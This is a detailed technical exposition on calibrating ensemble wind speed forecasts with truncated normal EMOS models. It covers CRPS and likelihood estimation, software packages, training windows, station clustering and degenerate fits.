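Suppose four ensemble members predict wind speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s. Their mean is 2.5 m/s. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 5, so the variance is 5/4 = 1.25. If past data have given a = −0.5, b² = 1, c² = 1.5 and d² = 2, then

μ = −0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 2 and σ² = 1.5 + 2 × 1.25 = 4,

so the location and the scale are both 2 m/s. This is the calm-morning forecast of the previous section.

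Some authors compute S² by dividing by the number of members, as here, and others, including Baran and Lerch, divide by one less. Dividing by one less gives a variance of 1.67 instead of 1.25, and a fitted d² of 1.5 instead of 2 would then produce the same forecast. The choice does not affect the forecasts as long as the ensemble size stays the same, but it matters when copying coefficients from one program into another.

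On this morning, the mean of the corrected forecast is 2.58 m/s, slightly higher than the ensemble mean, even though the intercept is −0.5. Truncation raises the mean by 0.58 m/s, which more than cancels the intercept. The intercept by itself therefore does not imply that the ensemble predicts half a metre per second too much wind. The table shows results for other ensemble means, with the same coefficients and an ensemble variance of 1.25.

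| Ensemble mean (m/s) | Location μ (m/s) | Mean of the forecast (m/s) | Change in that mean per 1 m/s of ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 6.01 | 0.99 |

The rule is linear in the location, but the mean of the forecast follows a curve that flattens toward zero. To find its slope, recall that the mean is μ + σλ, where λ = φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ). The derivative of λ with respect to μ/σ is −λ(μ/σ + λ), so the mean changes with the location at the rate

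1 − λμ/σ − λ².

The variance of the truncated distribution is σ² multiplied by the same factor, which is close to 1 in strong wind and 0.36 when the location is zero. Because b² = 1 here, the factor is also the change in the forecast mean for each 1 m/s increase in the ensemble mean.

A flattening curve makes sense for wind because, when the ensemble predicts almost no wind, the real wind can easily be stronger but not much weaker. The average outcome should therefore lie above the prediction. But the location and scale of the truncated normal fully determine the curve's shape, so no coefficient adjusts it separately. The gamma model of Scheuerer and Möller and the log-normal model of Baran and Lerch apply the linear formula to the mean itself, which avoids the curve.

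Unlike in Gaussian EMOS, the spread of the ensemble also affects the mean of the forecast. If the four members all predicted 2.5 m/s, the ensemble variance would be zero, the scale would fall to 1.22 m/s and the forecast mean would be 2.14 m/s. With the same ensemble mean but an ensemble variance of 5, the scale would be 3.39 m/s and the forecast mean 3.57 m/s. A single-number forecast should therefore come from the truncated distribution, whose median minimizes the average absolute error and whose mean minimizes the average squared error. In light wind, the location μ is too low for either purpose.

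### Different weights for different members

Equal weights ignore useful information if some members are consistently better than others. In the Pacific Northwest test of Gaussian EMOS, forcing the five weights to be equal made the scores up to 7% worse. But each separate weight adds a coefficient to estimate. The eight-member Washington ensemble needs 11 coefficients, and the German Weather Service's COSMO-DE ensemble needs 23. COSMO-DE has 20 distinct members because it combines boundary conditions from four global models with five versions of the regional model. Scheuerer and Möller considered 23 coefficients too many to estimate separately for each station, even with 100 days of data.

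They solved this by dividing the coefficients between the station and the region. At station s, their model is

μ_s = a_s + b_s(w₁f_s1 + … + w_mf_sm) and σ_s² = cξ_s² + dS_s².

The weights w₁, …, w_m are nonnegative and add up to one. The weights, c and d are the same at every station, and only a_s, b_s and the local error variance ξ_s² differ between stations. The reasoning is that a hill or a valley can change the bias over a few kilometres, whereas the relative quality of the members depends more on the weather than on the place. The fit has two steps. The first uses the plain ensemble mean and a constant scale to estimate the three local quantities. The second holds those fixed and pools all the stations to estimate the weights, c and d.

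Many ensembles fall between fully exchangeable and fully distinct. The Hungarian ensemble that Baran and Baran used has one control run and ten exchangeable members. The location parameter in their model therefore has one coefficient for the control run and one for the mean of the other ten. This is only one more coefficient than a fully exchangeable ensemble needs, and it lets the control run, which starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, have more weight than any other member.

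The same idea works for members of different resolution. Baran and Lakatos combined 50 ECMWF members on a 9 km grid with 100 members on a 36 km grid, and used

μ = a + b_H²f̄_H + b_L²f̄_L and σ² = c² + d²S²,

where f̄_H and f̄_L are the means of the high- and low-resolution members and S² is the variance of all 150 together. They did not give each group its own variance term, because earlier work with similar ensembles had shown no significant gain from a more complex formula for the scale. Nor does replacing S² with the variance of the group means seem to help. Baran and Lerch report that this smaller variance made the forecasts worse.

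The dual-resolution study tested whether adding low-resolution forecasts to high-resolution ones improves the ensemble. One high-resolution run takes about as much computing time as 40 low-resolution runs, so the 100 low-resolution members take about as much as 2.5 high-resolution ones. The test ran from September 2023 to May 2024, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Before correction, the 100 low-resolution members alone were clearly the worst of the three ensembles, and the 50 high-resolution members alone were slightly but significantly better by CRPS than all 150 combined from day 2 to day 8. Correction greatly reduced these differences. After correction, adding the low-resolution members to the high-resolution ones helped significantly only during the first two days.

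Adding detailed members to a coarse ensemble was more useful. Before correction, adding 32 detailed members to a 50-member coarse ensemble improved its CRPS by nearly 10% on the first day. After correction, according to the preprint by Baran and Lakatos (2025), every mixture with detailed members was significantly better than the coarse ensemble alone up to day 4. Correction had the larger effect, lowering the mean CRPS of these ensembles from about 1.3 m/s to between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, depending on the lead time.

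For winds above 10 or 15 m/s, the corrected 150-member forecast, with its extra weight, was significantly worse at every lead time than the corrected forecast from the 50 detailed members. Baran and Lakatos attribute this to the shortage of strong winds in the training data, which favours the model with fewer coefficients. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by fitting the larger model to a longer record.

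### Other measures of spread, and square roots

The variance of a small ensemble is sensitive to a single unusual member. Baran and Baran instead use the mean absolute difference (MD), which is the average distance between two members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Their formula for the scale is σ² = b₀² + b₁²MD. For the members 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, MD is 1.25 m/s and the variance is 1.25 m²/s². If the last member predicts 10 m/s instead of 4, the variance rises tenfold to 12.5 m²/s², while MD rises less than threefold to 3.5 m/s. Doubling every distance between members quadruples the variance but only doubles MD, so σ² grows more slowly with spread under their formula than under the one based on variance.

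Hemri and colleagues (2014) applied the truncated normal to the square root of wind speed. Squaring the result gives a right-skewed distribution at all wind speeds. For example, if the square root has a location of 3 and a scale of 0.5, the median wind speed is 9 m/s and the central 90% interval is 4.7 to 14.6 m/s, which extends further above the median than below it. The transformation therefore addresses the main doubt about the truncated normal, its near-symmetry in strong wind. But if the fit minimizes the CRPS of the square roots, an error of 1 m/s counts for about half as much at 16 m/s as at 4 m/s, so the coefficients depend more on light winds.

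Baran and Baran tried square roots in exploratory tests at three Hungarian wind farms and found no improvement. They also report no gain from using the ensemble variance, but they refer to the location parameter, where one would expect the scale parameter, so it is unclear which formula they tested. Both results come from less than a year of wind data at 100 m above the ground, where calm is rarer than at 10 m. They are a reason to start with the untransformed model, but they may not hold at ordinary weather stations.

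## How are the coefficients estimated from past forecasts and observations?

The coefficients a, b, c and d come from a search over past forecasts whose outcomes forecasters already know. For any trial set of coefficients, the link functions turn each past ensemble into a location and a scale, which define a truncated normal forecast. Scoring each of these forecasts against the wind speed that followed, and averaging over all n cases, gives a single number for the trial set:

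mean score = (1/n) × [CRPS(F₁, y₁) + … + CRPS(F_n, y_n)].

The fitted coefficients are the ones that make this number smallest.

Gneiting and colleagues introduced this method in 2005 and called it minimum CRPS estimation. They presented it as one case of a general approach, which is to choose a proper score that suits the problem and find the coefficients that minimise its mean over the training data. Because the score is proper, the estimates should be close to the true coefficients if the model is correct and there are enough data.

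The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the observation. Minimising the sum of these scores over independent observations is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimation in statistics. This is because the likelihood is the product of the densities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the scores.

### The CRPS in closed form

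Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the distance of the observation from the location in units of the scale, and let p = Φ(μ/σ) be the share of the normal distribution that remains after truncation. The CRPS of a truncated normal forecast is then

CRPS = (σ/p²) × {zp[2Φ(z) + p − 2] + 2pφ(z) − Φ(√2 μ/σ)/√π}.

To derive this, split the integral at the observation, as Baran and Lerch (2015), in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, do for a related model:

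CRPS = ∫₀^y F(x)² dx + ∫_y^∞ [1 − F(x)]² dx.

Write Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) for the upper-tail probability of the standard normal distribution, and substitute t = (x − μ)/σ. Then 1 − F becomes Q(t)/p, F becomes [p − Q(t)]/p, and the lower limit becomes −μ/σ. Expanding the square in the first integral produces a Q² term that joins up with the second integral, so that

CRPS = (σ/p²) × {∫ [p² − 2pQ(t)] dt + ∫ Q(t)² dt},

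where the first integral runs from −μ/σ to z and the second from −μ/σ to infinity. Integration by parts solves both. An antiderivative of Q is tQ − φ, and one of Q² is tQ² − 2φQ − 2∫φ². The remaining integral is easy because φ(t)² is proportional to exp(−t²), which is again a normal curve, narrower by a factor of √2. From −μ/σ to infinity it equals Φ(√2 μ/σ)/(2√π), which gives the last term of the formula. Everything else that comes from the lower limit cancels.

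When μ is far above zero, p and Φ(√2 μ/σ) are both close to 1, and the formula becomes the one for an ordinary normal forecast, σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}.

It is worth checking the formula before copying it from a paper, because two papers contain what are presumably misprints. Phipps and colleagues call the observation y but print an x in its place inside Φ(z). The log-normal paper by Baran and Lerch calls the observation x but prints a y inside φ(z). A programmer who took the x of Phipps and colleagues to be the ensemble mean would get a CRPS of −1.0 m/s for the calm-morning forecast and an observation of 12 m/s, which is impossible for an integral of squares. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, publishes the code it uses for this purpose. Its *Source code for improver.calibration.emos_calibration* has the observation in all three places, in agreement with the formula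 above.

For the calm morning, μ = σ = 2 m/s, so p is 0.841. An observation of 3 m/s gives z = 0.5, and the three terms in the braces are 0.094, 0.592 and −0.520. Multiplying their sum by σ/p² gives a CRPS of 0.47 m/s. The expectation form of the CRPS gives the same value. By a formula in Baran, the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the observation is 1.365 m/s. Half the average distance between two draws is 0.893 m/s, and subtracting it leaves 0.47 m/s.

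### How the two scores treat an outlier

The logarithmic score of the same forecast is z²/2 + log(σp) + ½ log(2π). The table gives both scores for several observations.

| Observation (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.44 |
| 12 | 8.53 | 13.94 |

The logarithmic score is lowest when the observation is at the peak of the density, 2 m/s, while the CRPS is lowest when it is at the median, 2.40 m/s. Jordan and colleagues show the same difference for a gamma forecast.

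The useful comparison between the two columns is how fast each score grows with the error. Comparing them entry by entry, or taking ratios within the last column, would be a mistake because the logarithmic score has no fixed zero. Measuring the wind in knots would add 0.66 to every entry in that column. The slope of the CRPS with respect to the observation is 2F(y) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so another 1 m/s of error never adds more than 1 m/s to the score. The logarithmic score contains z², so it grows at an increasing rate. If the observation were 22 m/s instead of 12, the CRPS would rise by 10, to 18.5 m/s, while the logarithmic score would rise by 37.5, to 51.4.

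This affects the coefficients because the fit balances the outlier against all the other days. Suppose we widen the calm-morning forecast by raising the scale from 2 to 3 m/s. The score improves for an observation of 12 m/s and gets slightly worse for one of 3 m/s. Under the logarithmic score, the improvement at 12 m/s offsets the loss on about 31 days with 3 m/s. Under the CRPS, it offsets the loss on about 16 such days. For an observation of 22 m/s, the number of days offset rises to 126 under the logarithmic score but stays at 16 under the CRPS.

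One large error can greatly increase a scale fitted by maximum likelihood. In an example with 40 forecasts in moderate wind, where truncation hardly matters, 39 of the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and the last error is 5 m/s. If only the scale is estimated, maximum likelihood gives 1.26 m/s and minimum CRPS gives 1.05 m/s. If the last error is 10 m/s, the maximum likelihood estimate rises to 1.86 m/s, while the minimum CRPS estimate stays at 1.05 m/s.

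In a truncated model, an inflated scale also raises the forecast mean in light wind, unless the fit lowers the intercept to compensate.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the outlier. If the outlier comes from a faulty instrument, it should affect the fit as little as possible. If it comes from a real storm that the ensemble missed, a method that hardly reacts to it may assign too low a probability to the next storm.

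### Comparisons of the two methods

Gneiting and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with minimum CRPS on their Pacific Northwest forecasts, using Gaussian EMOS. The two-thirds prediction intervals from maximum likelihood were 4% wider for pressure and 9% wider for temperature. They contained 68.1% of the pressure observations and 72.7% of the temperature observations, both further from two-thirds than the shares for minimum CRPS. Minimum CRPS also had a slightly better logarithmic score on the test days, although maximum likelihood optimises that score on the training days. Gneiting and colleagues considered minimum CRPS clearly better, and many later post-processing studies adopted it. But the mean CRPS of the two methods differed by less than 1%, and the test covered only 39 days.

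A much larger comparison suggests that the real problem in such cases is the choice of distribution. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) fitted normal, logistic and Student's t distributions by both methods. They used about 581,000 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2011 to 2016, with ECMWF temperature forecasts up to four days ahead for 11 places in central Europe. The logistic and t distributions have heavier tails than the normal, and the t distribution has an extra parameter that sets how heavy its tails are.

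With the normal distribution, the two methods gave clearly different forecasts. At an Alpine station, the 90% intervals from maximum likelihood contained too many observations at some lead times, and those from minimum CRPS contained too few. Maximum likelihood had widened the whole distribution to cover the occasional large error, so too many observations fell in the middle of the PIT histograms. Minimum CRPS kept the centre of the distribution about right but left too many observations in the extreme bins. Neither method could correct the normal distribution's tails, which were too light. With the t distribution, the two methods gave almost the same forecasts, which were much better calibrated. Across all stations and lead times, replacing the normal with the t distribution improved the CRPS in 80% of the fits by minimum CRPS and 86% of the fits by maximum likelihood.

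Gebetsberger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data, for which they knew the true coefficients. They drew 5,000 observations from logistic distributions and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted a normal distribution, maximum likelihood gave a larger scale than minimum CRPS. When they fitted the correct logistic distribution, both methods were right on average, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less between simulations. This agrees with theory, since no other consistent method has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples if the model is correct. They did not recommend one method over the other.

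Baran and Lerch (2015) used a model closer to the truncated normal. It forecasts wind speed with a weighted average of a truncated normal and a log-normal density, and they fitted all its coefficients by both methods for three ensembles.

| Ensemble | Mean CRPS, fitted by minimum CRPS (m/s) | Mean CRPS, fitted by maximum likelihood (m/s) | Uniform PIT rejected, minimum CRPS | Uniform PIT rejected, maximum likelihood |
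|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, Germany, 2010–11 | 1.030 | 1.034 | 68% | 25% |
| Hungarian, 2012–13 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0% | 1% |
| University of Washington, 2008 | 1.105 | 1.108 | 47% | 31% |

The last two columns show how often a statistical test rejected a flat PIT histogram in random samples of 2,500 cases, so lower is better. Maximum likelihood was at most 0.4% worse by CRPS and better calibrated on the two larger data sets, the reverse of what Gneiting and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the log-normal part can account for strong winds, so maximum likelihood does not have to widen the whole distribution to cover them. Maximum likelihood also took far less computation, because the mixture has a simple density but no closed formula for its CRPS.

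The coefficients were less stable than the scores. For the German data, the two methods produced about equally good forecasts, although the daily weights they gave to the truncated normal part had a correlation of only 0.06. Different combinations of weights, locations and scales can evidently produce similar distributions.

None of these three comparisons used a plain truncated normal, so the evidence for that case is indirect. The truncated normal's upper tail is as light as the normal distribution's, and it has no second component to represent strong winds. It therefore probably behaves like the Gaussian models, so if strong winds are more common than the distribution implies, maximum likelihood would make the forecasts too wide on most days. That makes minimum CRPS the safer default for the truncated normal, especially if the data may contain faulty records or if the forecaster will judge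 the results by CRPS. Maximum likelihood is preferable when the distribution fits well, because it uses the data more efficiently, and when the CRPS has no closed formula. It also lets forecasters compare models by the Akaike information criterion.

Fitting the model both ways is an easy check on the choice of distribution. If the two sets of forecasts differ noticeably, the distribution is probably wrong, and changing it will help more than changing the estimation method.

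### The fitting procedure, step by step

1. Choose the training pairs. For forecasts two days ahead, we need past forecasts for two days ahead, and only those whose outcomes have already arrived. When Gneiting and colleagues made their 48-hour forecast on 30 June 2000, the newest forecast they could learn from had started on 28 June. Their 40 training days reached back to 15 April, because the ensemble had not run every day. They also had to match the model's grid to the stations, which they did by interpolating between the four grid points around each one.

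2. Compute the mean f̄ and the variance S² of each past ensemble, in the same units as the observations.

3. Set starting values. A simple choice is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, which takes the ensemble's own mean and variance as the location and the squared scale. But if the link function squares c, a search can get stuck at c = 0, just as it can at b = 0, so a small positive value is safer. In a system that refits every day, yesterday's coefficients are usually a good start.

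4. For the current coefficients, compute μ and σ for every pair, put them into the closed formula and average the results.

5. Change the coefficients to lower that average, and repeat. The usual method is the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm, or BFGS. Newton's method would use the first and second derivatives of the mean score to jump to the lowest point of a fitted parabola. BFGS is a quasi-Newton method, which means that it needs only the first derivatives and builds up an estimate of the second ones from how the first ones change between steps. The search stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. It can stop in a local minimum, and Gneiting and colleagues warn that the result can depend on the starting values, so it is worth trying several.

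6. Keep the scale positive throughout. Squaring c and d does this, except when c is zero and all members agree. Gebetsberger and colleagues instead make the logarithm of the scale a linear function of the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation. Any real coefficients then give a positive scale, but the formula fails if the ensemble has no spread at all.

7. Put the mean and variance of today's ensemble into the link functions with the fitted coefficients to get the location and scale of the new forecast.

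In a rolling scheme, the training period then moves forward by one day and the procedure starts again. Phipps and colleagues do this for wind power, using the 40 most recent days. The appropriate training length and the response to a failed search both depend on the data.

The closed formula can become inaccurate in step 4 if the search tries a location far below zero. At μ = −8σ, p is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the smallest difference from 1 that double-precision numbers can represent. The terms in the braces then nearly cancel, and rounding error dominates the result. The Met Office's code replaces the score with 999,999 if μ/σ is not finite, which steers the search away from such values. It also tests whether μ/σ is at least −3, but it joins the two tests with "or", so a finite ratio below −3 still passes.

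### Software

Three packages for the statistical language R and one system in Python cover the truncated normal.

| Software | What it minimises | Search method | How it keeps the scale positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| crch (R) | Logarithmic score by default, CRPS on request | BFGS by default | Logarithmic link by default |
| ensembleMOS (R) | CRPS by default, logarithmic score on request | BFGS by default, Nelder–Mead on request | Squared coefficients by default |
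| IMPROVER (Python) | CRPS | Nelder–Mead | Squared coefficients |
| scoringRules (R) | Nothing: it only computes the scores | The user's choice | The user's choice |

The defaults matter most in crch. According to Zeileis, Messner and Stauffer (2025), in *Package 'crch'*, the function `trch` fits a truncated model without the extra setting that `crch` needs, but the user must still set the lower limit to zero. To reproduce the model of Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting for exchangeable members, one would write

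`trch(wind ~ ensmean | ensvar, data = train, left = 0, type = "crps", link.scale = "quadratic")`.

The term before the vertical bar sets the location, and the term after it sets the squared scale. With the quadratic link, the two variance coefficients are estimated directly instead of as squares, so they can be negative and the user should check their signs.

The package ensembleMOS is the closest to the 2010 method as published. By default it minimises the CRPS with BFGS (R Documentation, *Control parameters for truncated normal EMOS models*), and it can remove negative member weights one round at a time, as Gneiting and colleagues did. Its fitting function selects the training days itself and can start each search from the previous day's estimates (R Documentation, *Truncated normal EMOS modeling*). The training period has no default length. Version 0.8.2 dates from March 2018 (RDocumentation,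 2018), so the package may need some care with current versions of R.

Jordan and colleagues' R package scoringRules has two functions, `crps_tnorm` and `logs_tnorm`, that compute the CRPS and the logarithmic score for given locations, scales and limits. Users can combine these scores with any formula for μ and σ, including link functions that the other packages do not offer, and pass the result to R's general optimiser, `optim`.

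IMPROVER is the Met Office's post-processing system. In slides, the Met Office (2022) listed 10 m wind speed among the variables for which it had set up EMOS, and reported significant benefits for forecasts at individual sites. IMPROVER's documentation gives the truncated normal as its example for wind speed. The system can fit one set of coefficients for all sites or one for each, and it can return the corrected forecast as percentiles, probabilities or a new set of ensemble members.

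IMPROVER's developers first tried BFGS but abandoned it because the results disagreed with those from R. They now use the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no derivatives. For four coefficients, it keeps five trial sets at a time and repeatedly replaces the worst with a better one. The default tolerance for stopping is 0.02, in the units of the forecast variable. That is precise enough for a daily forecast, but it is larger than any of the differences in CRPS between the two estimation methods in the 2015 wind study, so using IMPROVER for such a comparison would require a tighter tolerance.

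## How much past data does the fit need, and when does it fail?

Fitting the four coefficients separately for each station requires about two months of past forecasts, and a year or more usually works better. Combining data from similar stations reduces the number of days needed. With too few data, a single storm can push the fitted location far below zero, where very different coefficients give almost the same forecast.

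### Short and long training windows

A rolling scheme fits the correction to only the most recent days, while a fixed training period means fitting it once to a long archive and keeping the result for months. Recent days resemble tomorrow more closely because they come from the same season and usually from the same version of the weather model. But there are few of them, so chance affects the coefficients more. This is the bias–variance trade-off.

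If the errors of the ensemble mean have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, their average over 30 independent days has a standard error of 0.37 m/s, which is not much smaller than a typical bias of 0.5 m/s. The standard error falls to 0.26 m/s over 60 days and 0.10 m/s over a year. Strong winds are a greater problem, because a wind speed that occurs on one day in 50 is absent from about 55% of 30-day windows and makes up at least a thirtieth of the data in the rest.

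The table lists the window lengths that four studies of wind speed tried and chose.

| Study | Forecasts | Lengths tried (days) | Length chosen (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran and Lerch | Pacific Northwest, 2008 | 15 to 40 | 30 |
| Scheuerer and Möller | Germany, 2012 | 30 to 80 | 70 |
| Baran and Lakatos | Worldwide, 2023–24 | 30, 60 and 90 | 60 |
| Kocsis and Baran | Worldwide, 2025 | 30 and 60, among others | 60 |

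In the German study, lengthening the training window from 30 to 50 days lowered the mean CRPS of the truncated normal midday forecasts from 0.693 to 0.681 m/s. Extending it to 80 days lowered the CRPS only to 0.679 m/s. Scheuerer and Möller had expected wind forecasts to need a longer window than temperature forecasts, because wind forecast errors seemed to differ less between seasons than between places. Baran and Lakatos chose 60 days partly to limit computing time.

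Kocsis and Baran found that a 30-day window gave unstable models for forecasts more than 10 days ahead. The ensemble probably contains so little information about any particular day that far ahead that 30 cases cannot determine how the location and scale should depend on it. The fit can only use forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so a 60-day window for forecasts 15 days ahead reaches back about 75 days.

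### Several years of data

A fit can use several years of data without mixing summer with winter. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compared a 40-day rolling window with two ways of using earlier years. One added the 81 days centred on the same date in each earlier year. The other fitted the model once to four years of data and let every coefficient follow a smooth curve through the seasons. All three methods used a normal distribution to forecast temperature up to three days ahead at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Both methods that used earlier years improved the CRPS by about 3–5% over the 40-day window, whose coefficients fluctuated sharply from day to day.

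Old data can be a problem because the weather model may have changed since. Lang and colleagues tested this with ECMWF's switch to a finer grid in March 2016, which altered the height of the model's terrain. When all the data from earlier years predated the switch, the multi-year methods still did better in the plains and foothills but lost their advantage in the Alps. They regained it once the archive included some data from the new version.

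*Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts* (Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues, 2014) fitted separate models for each station to ECMWF forecasts of temperature, rain and wind from 2002 to 2014. The best training windows were between 365 and 1,816 days long.

No such archive exists for a new forecasting system. Kocsis and Baran had only 153 days of forecasts from ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, and the centre replaced that version in May 2026. Forecasters can sometimes rerun the new model for past dates, but otherwise they have to get more data from other stations.

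### One station, all stations or similar stations

A local fit uses data from a single station. A regional fit pools all stations and gives them the same coefficients. Even a short window then contains many cases, but the fit cannot correct a bias that affects only one valley. A semi-local fit pools stations that resemble one another.

Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, compared the three for the truncated normal. They used 18-hour wind forecasts from a 52-member European ensemble at 1,738 stations, with 80 days of training data and a test period from March to May 2014. Every correction in the table uses the ensemble mean and variance and has four coefficients.

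| Training data for each station | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Share of observations in the 96.2% interval | Mean width of interval (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ensemble) | 1.058 | 67.1% | 3.50 |
| All stations | 0.957 | 90.3% | 6.36 |
| The station alone | 0.790 | 88.7% | 5.12 |
| The station and the two nearest | 0.873 | 90.2% | 5.99 |
| The station and the two most similar | 0.766 | 89.9% | 5.16 |
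| Its cluster, one of 70 | 0.782 | 89.7% | 5.19 |

The regional fit improved on the raw ensemble by 10%, and the local fit improved on it by 25%. Adding data from the two nearest stations made the local fit worse, so distance is a poor guide to which stations' data to combine. The "most similar" stations in the table are those with the most similar distributions of observed wind and of forecast errors. For Ouessant, on France's north-western coast, these were mostly on coasts and islands in northern Europe, while for Vienna they were mostly inland in France, Germany and Poland.

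The clustering method works as follows.

1. For each station, take the wind speeds observed during the training window and compute 12 evenly spaced quantiles. Do the same for the errors of the ensemble mean. This describes the station by 24 numbers.

2. Group the stations by k-means clustering. In its simplest form, this method starts with k trial centres, assigns each station to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its stations and repeats until the groups stop changing.

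3. Fit one set of coefficients to the pooled data of each cluster, and use it for all stations in that cluster.

4. Repeat the whole procedure the next day with the new window. Regrouping the stations every day gave a CRPS 1–5% better than keeping the first grouping.

With 70 clusters, the average cluster has about 25 stations and 2,000 training cases, compared with 80 training cases for a local fit. Clustering also takes 70 searches a day instead of 1,738. Accuracy improved up to about 100 clusters, but the gains beyond 40 to 70 were small. With many more than 100, the clusters became too small and the fits became unstable.

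The local score in the table includes some substituted coefficients. In about 0.1% of cases, the local search failed even with 80 days of data, and Lerch and Baran used the station's previous coefficients instead. A model with 11 coefficients, which weighted the ensemble's component models separately, could not be fitted locally at all. Pooling data from ten similar stations made that model usable, but its CRPS of 0.770 m/s was no better than the simple model's 0.766 m/s.

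None of the fits brought the coverage close to 96.2%, so choosing better training data did not correct every fault in the forecasts. The test also covered only one spring. But later studies still used the method. Baran and Lakatos chose 90 clusters for their worldwide set of stations. Kocsis and Baran fitted the truncated normal locally and used 100 clusters for quantile regression, which has many more coefficients.

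### The exponential limit

One kind of failure comes from the truncated normal itself. For x ≥ 0, its density is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), and therefore to exp(μx/σ²) × exp(−x²/2σ²).

As μ falls towards minus infinity with σ²/|μ| fixed at m, the first factor stays exp(−x/m) and the second tends to 1 because σ grows without limit. The normalized density therefore tends to exp(−x/m)/m, the density of an exponential distribution with mean m.

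The table shows how quickly this happens when m is 2.5 m/s.

| Location μ (m/s) | Scale σ (m/s) | Mean (m/s) | Median (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Probability of more than 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 10 | 2.26 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 10.7% |
| −160 | 20 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 2.39 | 12.7% |
| −640 | 40 | 2.48 | 1.72 | 2.47 | 13.3% |
| Exponential limit | | 2.50 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 13.5% |

The first two locations differ by 120 m/s, but the means differ by only 0.17 m/s. If the second distribution were true, issuing the first would raise the expected CRPS by about 0.003 m/s, from a level of about 1.2. That increase is well below the Met Office's default stopping tolerance of 0.02. Statisticians call such parameters weakly identified, because the data determine the ratio σ²/|μ| fairly well but barely constrain μ or σ separately. A search can therefore change both parameters a lot with almost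 no change in the score.

### When maximum likelihood has no finite solution

For a single sample of wind speeds, without any ensemble, the maximum likelihood fit fails exactly when the sample's standard deviation equals or exceeds its mean. The logarithm of the truncated normal density depends on the observation x only through x and x², so maximum likelihood chooses μ and σ to match the sample's mean and mean square, and hence its standard deviation. A truncated normal's standard deviation is always smaller than its mean, so no μ and σ can match such a sample.

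Del Castillo (1994), in *The singly truncated normal distribution*, proved that the likelihood equations have a solution, which is unique, exactly when the sample's standard deviation (computed with divisor n) is smaller than its mean. Otherwise the likelihood approaches its upper limit only as μ goes to minus infinity, and the best fit is the exponential distribution with the sample's mean.

For five wind speeds of 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 5 m/s, the mean is 1.80 m/s and the standard deviation is 1.63 m/s. Maximum likelihood gives a location of about −9.7 m/s and a scale of about 4.8 m/s. If the last observation is 6 m/s instead of 5, the mean is 2.00 m/s and the standard deviation is 2.02 m/s, and there is no finite solution because the location goes to minus infinity.

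Del Castillo also simulated 5,000 samples of each of several sizes from an exponential distribution. The standard deviation reached the mean in 25% of samples of 10 and 36% of samples of 50, and theory implies that the share approaches one half as samples grow. More data therefore do not help if the true distribution is exponential, but they make the failure rarer if it is a truncated normal with moderate parameters. Del Castillo and Puig (1999), in *The best test of exponentiality against singly truncated normal alternatives*, showed that the most powerful unbiased test for telling the two distributions apart uses the ratio of standard deviation to mean.

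This condition does not apply exactly to EMOS, where μ and σ change with the ensemble. But when the ensemble has little skill, the fitted b² and d² can be close to zero, which makes the model nearly a single distribution for all days. The risk of failure should be greatest for forecasts at long lead times at a sheltered station, when a short training window contains many light winds and one storm.

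### Extreme winds and a penalty on the coefficients

Kocsis and Baran saw this pattern in their local fits, even though they minimized the CRPS instead of the logarithmic score. When the 60 training days included extremely strong winds, the search often produced a large negative location and a large scale, which "completely distorts the model performance".

Such a fit performs badly even though its distribution is close to an ordinary exponential, probably because the forecast barely changes with the ensemble mean unless b² is very large. At μ = −160 and σ = 20, raising the location by 1 m/s raises the forecast mean by only 0.014 m/s, compared with 0.63 m/s on the calm morning.

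The forecast mean can also be too sensitive to the ensemble spread, because it is now roughly σ²/|μ|. Suppose the fitted rule is σ² = 200 + 100S² and the location stays at −160 m/s. If the ensemble variance S² rises from 2 to 8, the forecast mean rises from 2.4 to 5.8 m/s, even though the ensemble mean has not changed.

Kocsis and Baran dealt with this by adding a penalty to the CRPS summed over the training period. Whenever the absolute values of the estimated parameters added up to more than 50, the penalty was 0.1% of the sum of the parameters' squares. With b = d = 0, the pair μ = −160 and σ = 20 corresponds to a = −160 and c = 20. The absolute values add up to 180, so the penalty is 0.001 × (25,600 + 400) = 26. Over 60 days with a mean CRPS of 1.2 m/s, the unpenalized sum would be about 72. Replacing μ = −40 and σ = 10 with this pair could lower that sum by only about 0.2, so the penalty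 far exceeds the gain.

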